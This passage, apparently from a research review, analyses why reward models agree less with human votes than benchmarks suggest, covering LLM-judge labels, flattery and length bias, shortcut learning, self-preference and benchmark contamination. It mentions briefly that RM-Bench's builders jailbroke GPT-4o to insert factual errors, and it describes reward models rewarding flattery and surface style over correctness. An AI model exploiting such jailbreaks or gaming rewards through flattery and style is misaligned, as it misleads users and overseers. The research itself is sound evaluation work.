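Constructed pairs can also isolate a specific fault. UltraRM-13B preferred the refusal in only 18% of RewardBench's dangerous-request pairs, but it preferred the helpful answer in 94.8% of the pairs with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Together, these results show that the model rewards compliance whether or not the request is dangerous. This fault could not show up in PPE's votes, which exclude harmful conversations.

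The argument for including only pairs with defensible labels holds for questions that have a right answer, and it is a good reason to keep such benchmarks. It is weaker for other questions. A benchmark builder can't check which of two competent poems about a goldfish is better, so this rule would exclude that pair, along with most other close calls of taste. High accuracy on the remaining pairs is evidence of skill, but of a narrower skill than predicting what users prefer.

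In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tried to construct pairs that depend on preference but still have a fixed correct choice. They had seven language models write four answers to each of 1,097 prompts, each with a different combination of formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model then read all four answers and wrote a new prompt for each, designed to make that answer right and the other three wrong. In one set, which defines armed robbery, the short, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and the long, casual one goes with a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers.

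These pairs are entirely synthetic, and they are hard. Of the 24 reward model configurations that Zhou and Li tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the best pairwise accuracy, at 70.0%. That is far below its RewardBench score and close to its 70.6% on the PPE votes. It picked the best of four answers 49.2% of the time. Assuming independent errors across pairs predicts 34%, while assuming separate noise in each answer's score predicts about 47%. This supports using the second assumption for RewardBench 2 as well.

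RMGAP is difficult even though its answers are clearly different from one another. Zhou and Li required any two answers to differ by at least eight steps in total across the five scales, each with five levels. The reward model has to work out from the prompt which style the user needs, and small changes in the prompt's wording can change its ranking. When Zhou and Li worded each prompt in three ways with the same meaning, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked the four answers identically under all three only 58% of the time.

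Zhou and Li name their reliance on synthetic text as a limitation. Language models wrote both the requests and the answers, so the texts may share habits that human writing lacks, and the reward models might rank differently on text written by people. Each label also depends on a model having written a prompt that suits only one answer. Other models reviewed the results, but people inspected only a random 20% of the benchmark, so human readers might have agreed with the best reward model on some of the 30% of pairs it gets wrong.

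## Second explanation: model-made labels encode different preferences

Suppose an LLM judge labels the training pairs, and its labels match people's choices 68% of the time. This is a realistic figure, since GPT-4o agrees with 67.7% of the PPE votes. Suppose also that a reward model trained on these labels reproduces the judge's choice on 95% of new pairs. The reward model then agrees with people in two situations: when it copies a choice that people share, and when it fails to copy a choice that people reject. If the copying errors have nothing to do with what people prefer, then

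agreement with people = 0.68 × 0.95 + 0.32 × 0.05 = 0.66

This reward model would score 95% on a test with the judge's labels and 66% on a test with people's labels. The gap comes from the labels rather than a fault in training, since the judge's labels differ from people's choices on about one pair in three.

If the judge agrees with people at rate a, and the reward model copies the judge at rate c, the formula for the reward model's agreement with people is ac + (1 − a)(1 − c). With a at 68%, perfect copying gives the maximum agreement, 68%, and INF-ORM's 64.2% on the PPE votes corresponds to a copying rate of about 89%. If the formula held exactly, neither a larger base model nor more pairs from the same judge could close the gap.

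Some of the judge's disagreement with people would remain even if it had perfectly average human tastes, because people also disagree with one another.

### When a reward model departs from its labels

The formula assumes that the reward model's copying errors are random, and they usually are not. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two answers 70% of the time, with no pattern to the exceptions. If people also pick the longer answer 70% of the time, the judge and people agree on 58% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Only length predicts the judge's labels, so a reward model trained on them learns to score every longer answer higher. It then agrees with people on 70% of pairs, 12 percentage points more than the judge does.

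If people pick the longer answer only 40% of the time, the judge agrees with them on 46% of pairs and the reward model on 40%. Training removes the inconsistency in the judge's choices and turns its consistent preference into a rule. This raises agreement with people if they share that preference and lowers it otherwise.

Training can tolerate a good deal of random labeling error. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly swapped "chosen" and "rejected" on a growing share of pairs in HH-RLHF, a well-known set of human preference data. Halving the chosen answer's average lead over the rejected one required swapping 16% of pairs for a model with 86 million parameters and 33% for one with 2 billion.

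Collecting more labels from the same LLM judge does not average out consistent differences between its preferences and people's. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines this bias as any difference between the probability that people prefer one answer to another and the probability that the judge does.

### Training on GPT-4o's labels and on people's

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) came closest to a controlled test of this explanation in *CHEEMS*. They trained Chinese-language reward models from the same base model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, using GPT-4o's labels in one case and human labels in another.

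The CheemsBench test set has 1,146 prompts from public datasets and 1,346 instructions from real users. Each has five answers from various language models. Several annotators each compared three of the five answers. Where their choices formed a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, an algorithm treated the answers as tied. This left 17,600 pairs with a clear winner.

For training, GPT-4o labelled 332,370 pairs and people labelled 37,618. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

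| Training labels | RewardBench | CheemsBench, public prompts | CheemsBench, user instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.7 | 85.2 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4o, unprocessed | 82.2 | 77.8 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o, balanced for length | 86.5 | 79.0 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o, filtered by a human-trained model | 90.9 | 83.7 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o, balanced and filtered | 91.7 | 83.7 | 82.6 |
| People and processed GPT-4o together | 91.9 | 85.7 | 83.2 |

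The reward model trained on human labels agreed with people more often, by 7.4 points on the public prompts and 8.0 on the user instructions, even though it was trained on about a ninth as many pairs. The best reward model from another developer, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 75.4% and 74.8%, close to the model trained on unprocessed GPT-4o labels.

Part of the difference came from length. Although GPT-4o had been instructed to avoid length bias, the chosen answers in its share of the training data were on average 16% longer than the rejected ones, compared with 2% in the share labeled by people. Wen and colleagues balanced the data by discarding pairs from the larger group, which raised accuracy on CheemsBench by one to three points.

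Filtering helped more. Wen and colleagues first trained a reward model on the human labels, then used it to remove GPT-4o's labels until the rest formed a consistent ranking of the answers to each prompt. Together, the two steps recovered 5.9 of the 7.4 points on public prompts and the whole difference on user instructions. A small human-labelled set can therefore make a large machine-labelled set much more useful. The result does not show that GPT-4o's labels are good enough alone, because the filter was trained on human labels.

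Wen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o cannot fully capture human preferences, but the RewardBench results suggest that this may not be the full explanation. If GPT-4o's labels were sound but reflected different tastes, the model trained on them should do worse on CheemsBench but not on RewardBench, where most pairs have a winner for reasons other than taste. It trailed by 7.5 points on RewardBench too, almost exactly the same gap as on the other two tests, so the unprocessed labels seem to be worse training data for any purpose.

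Wen and colleagues also write that the human-labelled subset "performs poorly on RewardBench", probably because it is small. But on that benchmark it scored far higher than the unprocessed GPT-4o labels and only one to two points below the filtered ones.

GPT-4o's inconsistency may explain some of this. When it labelled the CheemsBench answers, 26% of its choices on public prompts and 32% on user instructions conflicted with the final ranking built from those choices, compared with 20% and 22% for people. This is the opposite of Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are noisier, but these human labels were unusually careful. The 29 annotators were full-time professionals, and two of them had to reach 90% agreement on each prompt. They settled disputes by discussing written guidelines rather than by personal judgment.

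Those guidelines also gave the human-trained model an advantage. The human training labels and the test labels came from the same procedure, in which annotators scored answers for harmlessness, truthfulness and helpfulness. Harmlessness included adherence to "core socialist values", which was not in the criteria given to GPT-4o. A model trained on the human labels could therefore learn the guidelines behind the test labels as well as the preferences of Chinese readers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports a similar advantage for human-labelled training data on held-out human preferences, and calls it natural for the same reason.

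The copying formula fails on this data. Wen and colleagues give two conflicting sets of scores for GPT-4o as a judge on CheemsBench, but in both, it scores at most 72.7% on each half. The reward model trained on GPT-4o's unprocessed labels agreed with people more often, scoring 77.8% and 74.3%. Training seems to have averaged out some of GPT-4o's inconsistency, as in the first of the two length examples. The 68% in the formula is therefore not a strict limit for reward models that learn from an LLM judge. Liu and colleagues, who combined human and model labels, also report a reward model that beats GPT-4o on a private human-labelled test, by 81.2% to 74.3%.

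Human labels don't guarantee better results either. Wen and colleagues trained the same base model on 13 existing preference datasets and tested each version on CheemsBench. Of the English sets, UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, scored highest on public prompts (76.8%) and was within 0.1 points of the top on user instructions (74.8%). Two human-labelled sets scored lower on both: a set of Arena votes (74.5% and 71.8%) and HelpSteer2 (71.3% and 73.6%). The datasets also differ in size and subject, and each figure comes from a single training run. Still, if model-made labels were the main reason reward models agree less with people, UltraFeedback should not have scored higher than the Arena votes.

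### Training on one kind of preference and testing on the other

Another way to look for different preferences is to train one model on human choices and another on machine choices, then test both models on both kinds of choice. If human and machine choices followed the same pattern, the two models would perform similarly on each test.

Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, did this with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. They used two datasets with both human and machine labels. P2C contains 5,000 pairs of sentences, with labels marking which sentence sounds more positive or more negative. Its machine labels come from GPT-3. In CoBBLEr, the labels mark which of two model-written answers fits a factual question better. The table shows accuracy in percent.

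| Trained on | Tested on | P2C | CoBBLEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| human labels | human labels | 49 | 80 |
| human labels | machine labels | 33 | 67 |
| machine labels | human labels | 34 | 69 |
| machine labels | machine labels | 66 | 75 |

Every model did better on the kind of label it was trained on. P2C allows ties, so guessing among its three options would be right about a third of the time. Neither P2C model did better than that on the other kind of label. The drop in accuracy was smaller on CoBBLEr, perhaps because judgments on factual questions depend less on taste.

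Das and colleagues suggest that machine preferences are easier to learn because they follow simpler cues. When asked which of two sentences was more positive, GPT-3 chose one about "terrific green tea matcha", while people chose one that said the food was exactly as the menu described it. Das and colleagues also scored how strongly the most expressive wording in each sentence conveyed the sentiment in question. Across P2C, GPT-3's choices correlated with which sentence scored higher, but people's did not. Machine labels were easier to learn on P2C, where the model trained and tested on them scored 66%, compared with 49% for the one trained and tested on human labels. On CoBBLEr, human labels were easier to learn, at 80% against 75%. However, CoBBLEr has only 50 questions, and both datasets use language models that are now several generations old.

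In *Too Good to Be Real?*, a much larger study, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found a more lopsided result. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and sorted the answers to each question into four levels by number of votes. They then asked language models to write answers aimed at each level, and had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, score all the answers for logic, emotion and expression. They trained a simple predictor on these scores to rank the four answers to a question.

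| Trained on | Tested on | Rank correlation | Top answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers | AI answers | 0.947 | 89.5% |
| real answers | AI answers | 0.759 | 80.0% |
| AI answers | real answers | −0.073 | 25.4% |

A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and guessing would find the top answer 25% of the time. The predictor trained on AI answers was almost perfect on other AI answers but useless on real ones. In answers meant to get more votes, language models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. On the real sites, answers with emotion and memorable expression tended to get more votes, while those with explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer. The predictor trained on real answers still worked on AI answers, so the language models must also have strengthened some of the qualities that real voters reward.

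The result resembles the drop from RewardBench to the PPE votes, but it is limited evidence about reward models for three reasons. First, votes on a public site measure engagement, which depends on who sees an answer and when, as well as on whether readers think it is good. Second, even a predictor trained and tested on real answers reached a correlation of only 0.359. Third, the predictor is not a reward model. Its input is a set of scores rather than the text, and its "synthetic" labels record the language model's target level, not which of two finished answers an LLM judge preferred.

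The third and most serious limit is that forum preferences may be a poor guide to side-by-side choices. Zhang and colleagues showed 100 people 134 pairs, each with a real answer and an AI answer to the same question, and asked which they would like or endorse. Participants chose the AI answer in 60.4% of comparisons, with a margin of error of about eight points, although they thought it the less human of the two in 93.3%. Arena visitors also choose between two answers side by side, so these judgments are closer to PPE votes than upvotes are, and they favour the AI's style. Wen and colleagues also found that a reward model trained on a small preference set from Zhihu agreed with CheemsBench annotators on only 46.3% and 48.7% of pairs, slightly worse than guessing.

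### What the preferences differ on

To find out which features people and models value differently, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in one feature at a time. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to add the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other because comparing the first rewrite with the original answer would also have measured any other changes that rewriting causes.

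In one of their examples, about the benefits of exercise, the plain answer says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the jargon version says that physical activity "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization".

Three people judged each pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs, which was also used to train INF-ORM.

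| Feature added | Reward models choose that answer | People choose that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often as the models |
| Agreement with the user | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

People mostly dislike padding and technical language when nothing else changes, while the reward models accept both far more readily. The two hardly disagree on structure, since both strongly favour lists. They also chose the flattering answer about equally often, but disagreed on roughly 40% of the flattery pairs. Across all five features, the reward models went against the human majority 39.4% of the time.

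Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judges chose the flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people, and also differed widely from people on length and vagueness. Developers use judges like these to label preference data, and a reward model trained on their labels would learn to value flattery more than people do.

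The origin of the reward models' own leanings is less clear. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, when only one answer had a list-like structure, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. The reward models favoured structure in 89.5% of the test pairs, which fits the earlier arithmetic in which a moderate leaning in the labels becomes a near-constant preference in the model. The labels favoured jargon only slightly (54.4%). The collection merges several datasets with labels from different sources, so the study cannot separate the effect of model-made labels from the reward models' tendency to exaggerate patterns in their training data.

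Further training can correct some of these preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature, and average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by more than 22 points for vagueness and by 17 for jargon, but rose by about four points for structure and for agreement with the user, which the models had not overvalued before. Average RewardBench scores hardly changed, so a reward model can move noticeably closer to people's preferences, or away from them, without that benchmark showing it.

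Each human figure has a margin of error of up to ten points because there were 100 pairs per feature. Three of the researchers rated the pairs for vagueness themselves, because the questions required knowledge of language-processing research.

### Reward models agree more with one another

If reward models made only random errors in predicting human preferences, their errors would not be correlated, and the models should agree with one another no more than with a reliable human ranking. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten open reward models, nine of them from the top 20 on RewardBench, with one another and with a human ranking. The human ranking came from 1.8 million comparisons by 12,515 users of EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things that have Wikipedia pages, such as sliced bread and bike lanes,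 and say which they rank higher. Each reward model scored every item on the site as an answer to the question of what is the greatest thing, person or concept ever.

Kendall's τ measures agreement as the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. Ignoring ties, this means two reward models order about 78% of item pairs the same way, while a reward model and the human ranking agree on about 65%. Noise in single votes is unlikely to explain the lower agreement with people, because the average item had been in 479 comparisons.

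People ranked the universe first, but the reward models ranked it 320th on average. Technology and electronics were in the human top 100, but the models ranked them about 630th and 3,970th. Half of the reward models put unconditional love first, and imagination, hope and happiness also ranked high. Christian and colleagues suggest that models that learn values from text may miss what matters to people with bodies and senses. More troublingly, they found that "Black people" fell from about 200th in the human ranking to about 6,590th in the average model ranking. They suspect that safety training is responsible, since names of groups often appear in the rejected answers.

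So the reward models share preferences that these people do not have, but those preferences may not come from an LLM judge's labels. All ten models start from Gemma 2 or a version of Llama 3, and Christian and colleagues found that the choice of base model affects the rankings even after controlling for RewardBench rank. The human task also differed, since visitors saw pictures and answered a looser question, and the visitors are not a representative sample of any population. Ranking Wikipedia topics is also very different from choosing between two answers to a request for help.

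### Judges that favour themselves and their relatives

An LLM judge may also rate its own answers above equally good answers from other models, a bias called self-preference. Zhang and colleagues list it, along with preferences for length and position, among the biases earlier researchers have documented in LLM judges.

A judge may often pick its own answers because they are better, so measuring self-preference requires a comparison with people. If people chose GPT-4o's answer in 55% of pairs and GPT-4o chose it in 70%, the extra 15 points would be a sign of self-preference. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, so self-preference cannot explain why its choices there differ from people's.

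Preference leakage extends the same bias to related models. Dawei Li and colleagues introduced the term in a 2025 paper, describing it as a form of contamination. Suppose a developer trains a small model on GPT-4o's answers and then uses GPT-4o to compare that model with a rival. The small model has picked up some of GPT-4o's phrasing and layout, so it may benefit from GPT-4o's bias toward its own style. The same can happen when the judge and the model it judges are versions of the same model.

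Reward models can inherit this bias through their labels. In the CHEEMS training data, GPT-4o labelled answers from a pool that included its own and those of three older OpenAI models. If its labels favoured these answers, a reward model trained on them would learn to score that style higher. A benchmark can hide the problem if it was built with the same or similar models. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers in one RewardBench subset, and GPT-4's scores determined the winners in several others, so a reward model trained on GPT-4's labels might score higher there by favouring a familiar style. The effect on RewardBench is probably small, because people checked these pairs and most of the chosen answers were plainly better.

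On PPE, a preference for one model's style does not raise accuracy in this way, because voters did not know which model had written which answer. However, self-preference in the narrow sense can do only limited damage. PPE's 20 chat models appear equally often, so each is in about a tenth of the pairs. Even if a bias toward GPT-4o changed a reward model's choice from right to wrong in a fifth of GPT-4o's pairs, overall accuracy would fall by only two percentage points. Leakage could reduce accuracy more, because many chat models have learned from the answers of a few leading ones, and a bias toward that common style would affect a much larger share of the pairs.

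## Third explanation: reward models learn surface cues and the benchmark itself

In preference data, the better answer is often also longer or more neatly formatted. A reward model can detect length or bullet points much more easily than a flaw in an argument, and using any feature that predicts the label lowers the training loss. The model may therefore come to rely on these surface features, which researchers call shortcut learning.

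A test set built the same way as the training set contains the same cue, so it can't expose the problem. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes shortcut learning as high accuracy on data like the training set and much lower accuracy on data where the cue no longer predicts the label, even though response quality varies as before.

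### How a cue can outweigh quality

Suppose the longer answer wins 80% of the training pairs, but is better in only 50% of the pairs the reward model scores in use. If the model looks only at length and gives the longer answer a lead of L, its average training loss is

0.8 × log(1 + exp(−L)) + 0.2 × log(1 + exp(L))

The loss is 0.69 when the lead L is 0 and falls to its minimum of 0.50 when L is log 4, about 1.39. At that lead, the model is right on 80% of test pairs that resemble the training data but on 50% of the pairs it scores in use.

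Now suppose the model also has a quality signal that points to the better answer 70% of the time, in training and in use, regardless of length. The loss is lowest when length counts for 1.39 points and the quality signal for log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Because length has the larger weight, the model always scores the longer answer higher, and the quality signal only changes the margin. Accuracy therefore stays at 80% on the test and 50% in use. A model that ignored length would be right 70% of the time in both, but it would score ten percentage points lower on the test.

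If the quality signal were right 90% of the time, its weight would be 2.20, enough to outweigh length. Shortcuts therefore do the most harm when quality is hard to judge, as it often is when comparing two decent answers from strong chat models.

Collecting more pairs from the same source would not help, because the weights depend on the proportions in the data. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a cue can gain weight in a simplified model of preference training. The cue may predict the winner directly, as length does here, or it may tend to occur alongside a real difference in quality and so help predict the winner too.

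### RM-Bench: the same content in three styles

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built a test that varies content and style separately. It has 1,327 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. For chat, the researchers used a jailbreak to make GPT-4o insert factual errors. For mathematics and code, they sampled many answers and kept one correct and one incorrect.

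GPT-4o's answers were detailed and used Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Liu, Yao and colleagues had the model remove the formatting to make a plain version, then summarise the plain version to make a short one. In the chat part, the right answers average 40 tokens in the short style and 423 in the Markdown style.

Each prompt therefore gives nine comparisons between a version of the right answer and a version of the wrong one. The styles match in the three Normal comparisons. The right answer has the richer style in the three Easy ones, and the wrong answer does in the three Hard ones.

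For example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a sentence that correctly says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong sentence's score to 4.66.

The table shows results, in percent, next to agreement with the PPE votes. The figures for Athene-RM-8B and WildReward-8B come from Peng and colleagues, and the others from the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper by Liu and colleagues.

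| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | PPE votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 63.6 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 92.4 | 75.2 | 45.5 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 | 64.2 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 89.8 | 76.6 | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 64.2 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 83.9 | 73.2 | 56.9 | 59.2 |
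| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 | 61.0 |
| WildReward-8B | 83.5 | 78.4 | 69.7 | 62.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 77.3 |

A reward model that could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones and had no preference for style would score 50% at every level, so a score clearly below 50% means that something other than chance leads the model to the wrong answer. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scores 71.9% when the styles match, so it can often tell the two answers apart. It scores 42.1% on Hard because the richer style outweighs the error. The first version of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored even lower on the Hard comparisons in mathematics (28.4%) and code (30.7%). Liu, Yao and colleagues warn that such a reward model could misguide a language model's training in these subjects.

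The bell-curve formula from the first explanation gives a rough estimate of how much style affects a reward model's scores. If b is the bonus the model gives to the richer style, its accuracy is Φ(d/s) on Normal, Φ((d + b)/s) on Easy and Φ((d − b)/s) on Hard. For Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, accuracy on Normal implies that d/s is 0.58, while accuracy on Easy and Hard implies that b/s is 0.64 and 0.78 respectively. Length and formatting thus move its scores slightly more than correctness does. For INF-ORM, d/s is 0.84 and b/s averages about 0.66, so its accuracy on Hard stays just above 50%.

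In ordinary use, style may lower a reward model's accuracy by much less than 47 points. If the richer answer were right half the time, Skywork's model would score 65.5%, the average of its Easy and Hard scores, which is only about six points below its Normal score.

A high Hard score doesn't prove that a reward model is unaffected by style either. An unaffected model would score about the same on all three levels. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model that can also serve as a reward model, scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, so it seems to favour the plainer answer.

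RM-Bench also ranks answers by correctness alone. That is reasonable for a proof or a program, but some readers might prefer a full, well-organised answer with one subtle mistake to a correct answer of two sentences. Summarising an answer can also change its content as well as its style, for example by removing the steps of a solution.

### Weakening the cues

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used rewrites to measure how much a trained reward model depends on a feature. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses similar rewrites during training. It applies simple rules to the chosen answer in each pair to neutralise its formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases while keeping its content. It then checks how much the chosen answer's lead over the unchanged rejected answer changes.

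Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 1.5. Removing the chosen answer's bullet points lowers its score to 1.4, so its lead falls from 0.5 to −0.1 and the preference flips. DynaCF adds a penalty for the flip, say 0.2, to the 0.6 change in the lead, which gives the pair a sensitivity of 0.8. The pair's weight in the loss is 1 minus the sensitivity, with a minimum of 0.1, so this pair would count a fifth as much as usual. When a pair has several rewrites, DynaCF averages the changes in the lead and uses the flip rate, which is the share of rewrites that score below the rejected answer. The flip rate also counts rewrites of answers that the model already scored below the rejected one, so it partly measures ordinary errors.

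Liu, Miao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3 with and without this weighting. With it, the Hard score on RM-Bench rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, while the Easy scores hardly changed. The gain depended on updating the weights during training. When they calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model's Hard score was 38.5%, below the 41.3% it reached without weighting.

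People labeled HelpSteer3, so the 41.3% also shows that a reward model can learn shortcuts from human labels. Model-made labels may make the problem worse.

However, the gains are less impressive than they look. A Hard score of 50.0% is still no better than guessing. Hard scores can also differ a lot between similar models. Liu, Miao and colleagues list the first version of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model at 54.9% and version 0.2, which was trained on nearly the same pairs, at 42.1%. They tested DynaCF only on RM-Bench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and those results don't show whether it raises agreement with human votes.

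Ye and colleagues try to reduce several cues at once. They treat changes such as lengthening an answer or making its tone more agreeable as a mathematical group of operations, and a good reward should be invariant under them, meaning that it stays the same when someone applies one. Averaging over every possible operation would take too much computation. In practice, they describe each answer by a few measured features, which can be as simple as its length or come from an LLM judge, and change the loss in two ways:

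- **A larger required lead.** If the two answers have similar surface features, the chosen one needs a bigger lead to reach the same loss. This puts more pressure on the model to learn from pairs in which the cues are of little use.
- **A correlation penalty.** The loss rises with the squared correlation between the rewards and each surface feature, calculated over a batch of answers.

Ye and colleagues report higher accuracy on preference datasets that differ from the training data. But the correlation penalty applies whether a feature is a shortcut or a real sign of quality. If detailed answers are better on some kind of prompt, the penalty makes the model less likely to learn that too.

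Another approach adds ties to the training data. Moya and colleagues use "tie" to mean a pair of equally good answers that differ in a surface feature, with each answer labeled "chosen" half the time. The average loss on a tie is lowest when both answers get the same score. In the example with length, adding one tie for each ordinary pair would reduce the weight of length from 1.39 to 0.57 and that of quality from 0.85 to 0.77, so quality would outweigh length. Accuracy in use would rise from 50% to 70%, but accuracy on a test built like the training data would fall from 80% to 70%, so a developer who looked only at that test would reject the improvement.

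Moya and colleagues study which ties are worth adding. A tie has no effect if the model already gives both answers the same score, so the rule that needs the least computation keeps the ties with the largest difference in score. They found that a carefully selected set of ties reduces reliance on surface features about as much as a larger random set. Their experiments use direct preference optimisation, without a separate reward model, and for this result they measured reliance on surface features, not agreement with human votes.

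### People like some of these cues too

All three methods assume that the cue has nothing to do with which answer is better, but human voters may disagree. A rule that always picks the longer answer matches 59.8% of the PPE votes, and people in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favoured lists about as strongly as the reward models did. A reward model that ignores such features may do better on RM-Bench but worse at predicting human votes.

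Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of votes. When the model can't detect any difference in quality between two answers, it agrees with 60% of the votes if it picks the longer one and 50% if it ignores length. The best weight for length in this case is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, which is well below the 1.39 the model learned in training but still above zero.

The scores of existing models fit this argument. Across the ten reward models that Peng and colleagues compared, agreement with the PPE votes correlates at 0.60 with the Easy score and −0.45 with the Hard score. WildReward-8B has the best Hard score of the ten but agrees with only 62.5% of the votes. The OffsetBias project built training data to counter such biases, with rejected answers that look good but contain errors. Its model resists style better than most of the others but agrees with only 59.2% of the votes, the lowest of the ten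 and slightly below the rule of picking the longer answer. Ten models, several of them closely related, are too few for firm conclusions.

In a more controlled comparison, Liu, Yao and colleagues tested four reward models, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different source. The one trained on Arena votes had the lowest average on RM-Bench, at 52.2%, and the one trained on HH-RLHF had the highest, at 60.1%. Arena votes may teach a reward model to value style, although noisy labels could also explain the low average.

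However, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has by far the best Hard score in the table and also the highest agreement with the votes. If that result is sound, a better quality signal can improve both scores at once.

### Overlap between training data and RewardBench

A reward model can also learn patterns that raise its score only on a particular benchmark. This happens most simply when the training data includes the benchmark's prompts. Lambert's GitHub note, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, reports such an overlap in the roughly 80,000 preference pairs used to train Skywork's first reward models.

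The overlap came mainly from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset. Its makers gave Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template and had it generate both the user's request and the answer. Some of these requests shared long runs of words with RewardBench prompts, including one about a personality game based on "20 Questions". Lambert would not have expected this method to produce such overlap. He suspects that Llama reproduced some of the prompts because Meta had trained it on them.

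His script looked for shared runs of at least seven words and found matches for 673 RewardBench prompts, more than a fifth of the benchmark. Of these, 530 were in mathematics and code. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Skywork-Reward* that the matches affected 5,402 training prompts. They also found matches for 800 RewardBench prompts in Preference 700K and for 381 in Nectar, two other popular datasets.

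Skywork's team removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and retrained both models. Both then scored higher on RewardBench, though their scores should have fallen if the overlap had inflated them. The table gives the scores in percent, and its figures for the PPE votes come from the team's later paper.

| Model | RewardBench before | RewardBench after | PPE votes before | PPE votes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
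| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 94.3 | 60.3 | 63.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 93.1 | 62.1 | 62.2 |

Some matching prompts remained in other parts of the data, but the team got nearly the same RewardBench results after removing those too. Shared prompts therefore explain little or none of the high scores. This is plausible because a model trained on a matching prompt has not necessarily been trained on the benchmark's two answers or its label. Cleaning the preference data also can't undo anything the underlying language model learned earlier.

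Developers can fit a model to a benchmark even when none of the training data overlaps with it, by using benchmark scores to make decisions. Skywork's team, for example, compared eight loss functions by their RewardBench scores. After filtering the data further, they trained a model that scored 96.8%, but they did not release it right away. They wanted to test it in RLHF first, and could not tell whether the score reflected overfitting or a better reward.

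### A shared lineage

Success on RewardBench also influenced which models and data other developers reused, which helps explain why 16 of its top 20 models have the same base model or very similar training data. For example, ArmoRM, which had ranked first on RewardBench, labelled 59,539 (73%) of the 81,973 pairs in Skywork's collection, while people labelled about 17%. INF-ORM and other models were then trained on the Skywork pairs. Any preference of ArmoRM's that helped on RewardBench could pass to models trained on its labels, whether or not people share that preference.

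Closely related reward models can score almost the same on RewardBench and still differ on other benchmarks. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.4% on RewardBench, close to Skywork's model of the same size, but agreed with only 52.3% of the PPE votes, compared with 63.6% for Skywork's. It also did badly on PPE's questions with checkable answers, so Liu and colleagues may have run it incorrectly.

Malik and colleagues see signs of "metric capture", meaning that developers have fitted their models to the first RewardBench. Scores on the two versions of the benchmark agree less for outside models than for the team's own. This evidence is indirect, because the team's models share a training method and draw on only two data mixtures, which would also make their scores move together. Another of their results also suggests metric capture. Skywork's data was especially helpful for safety and focus, which derive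 from parts of the first RewardBench, while a different mixture was better for factuality, a new domain.

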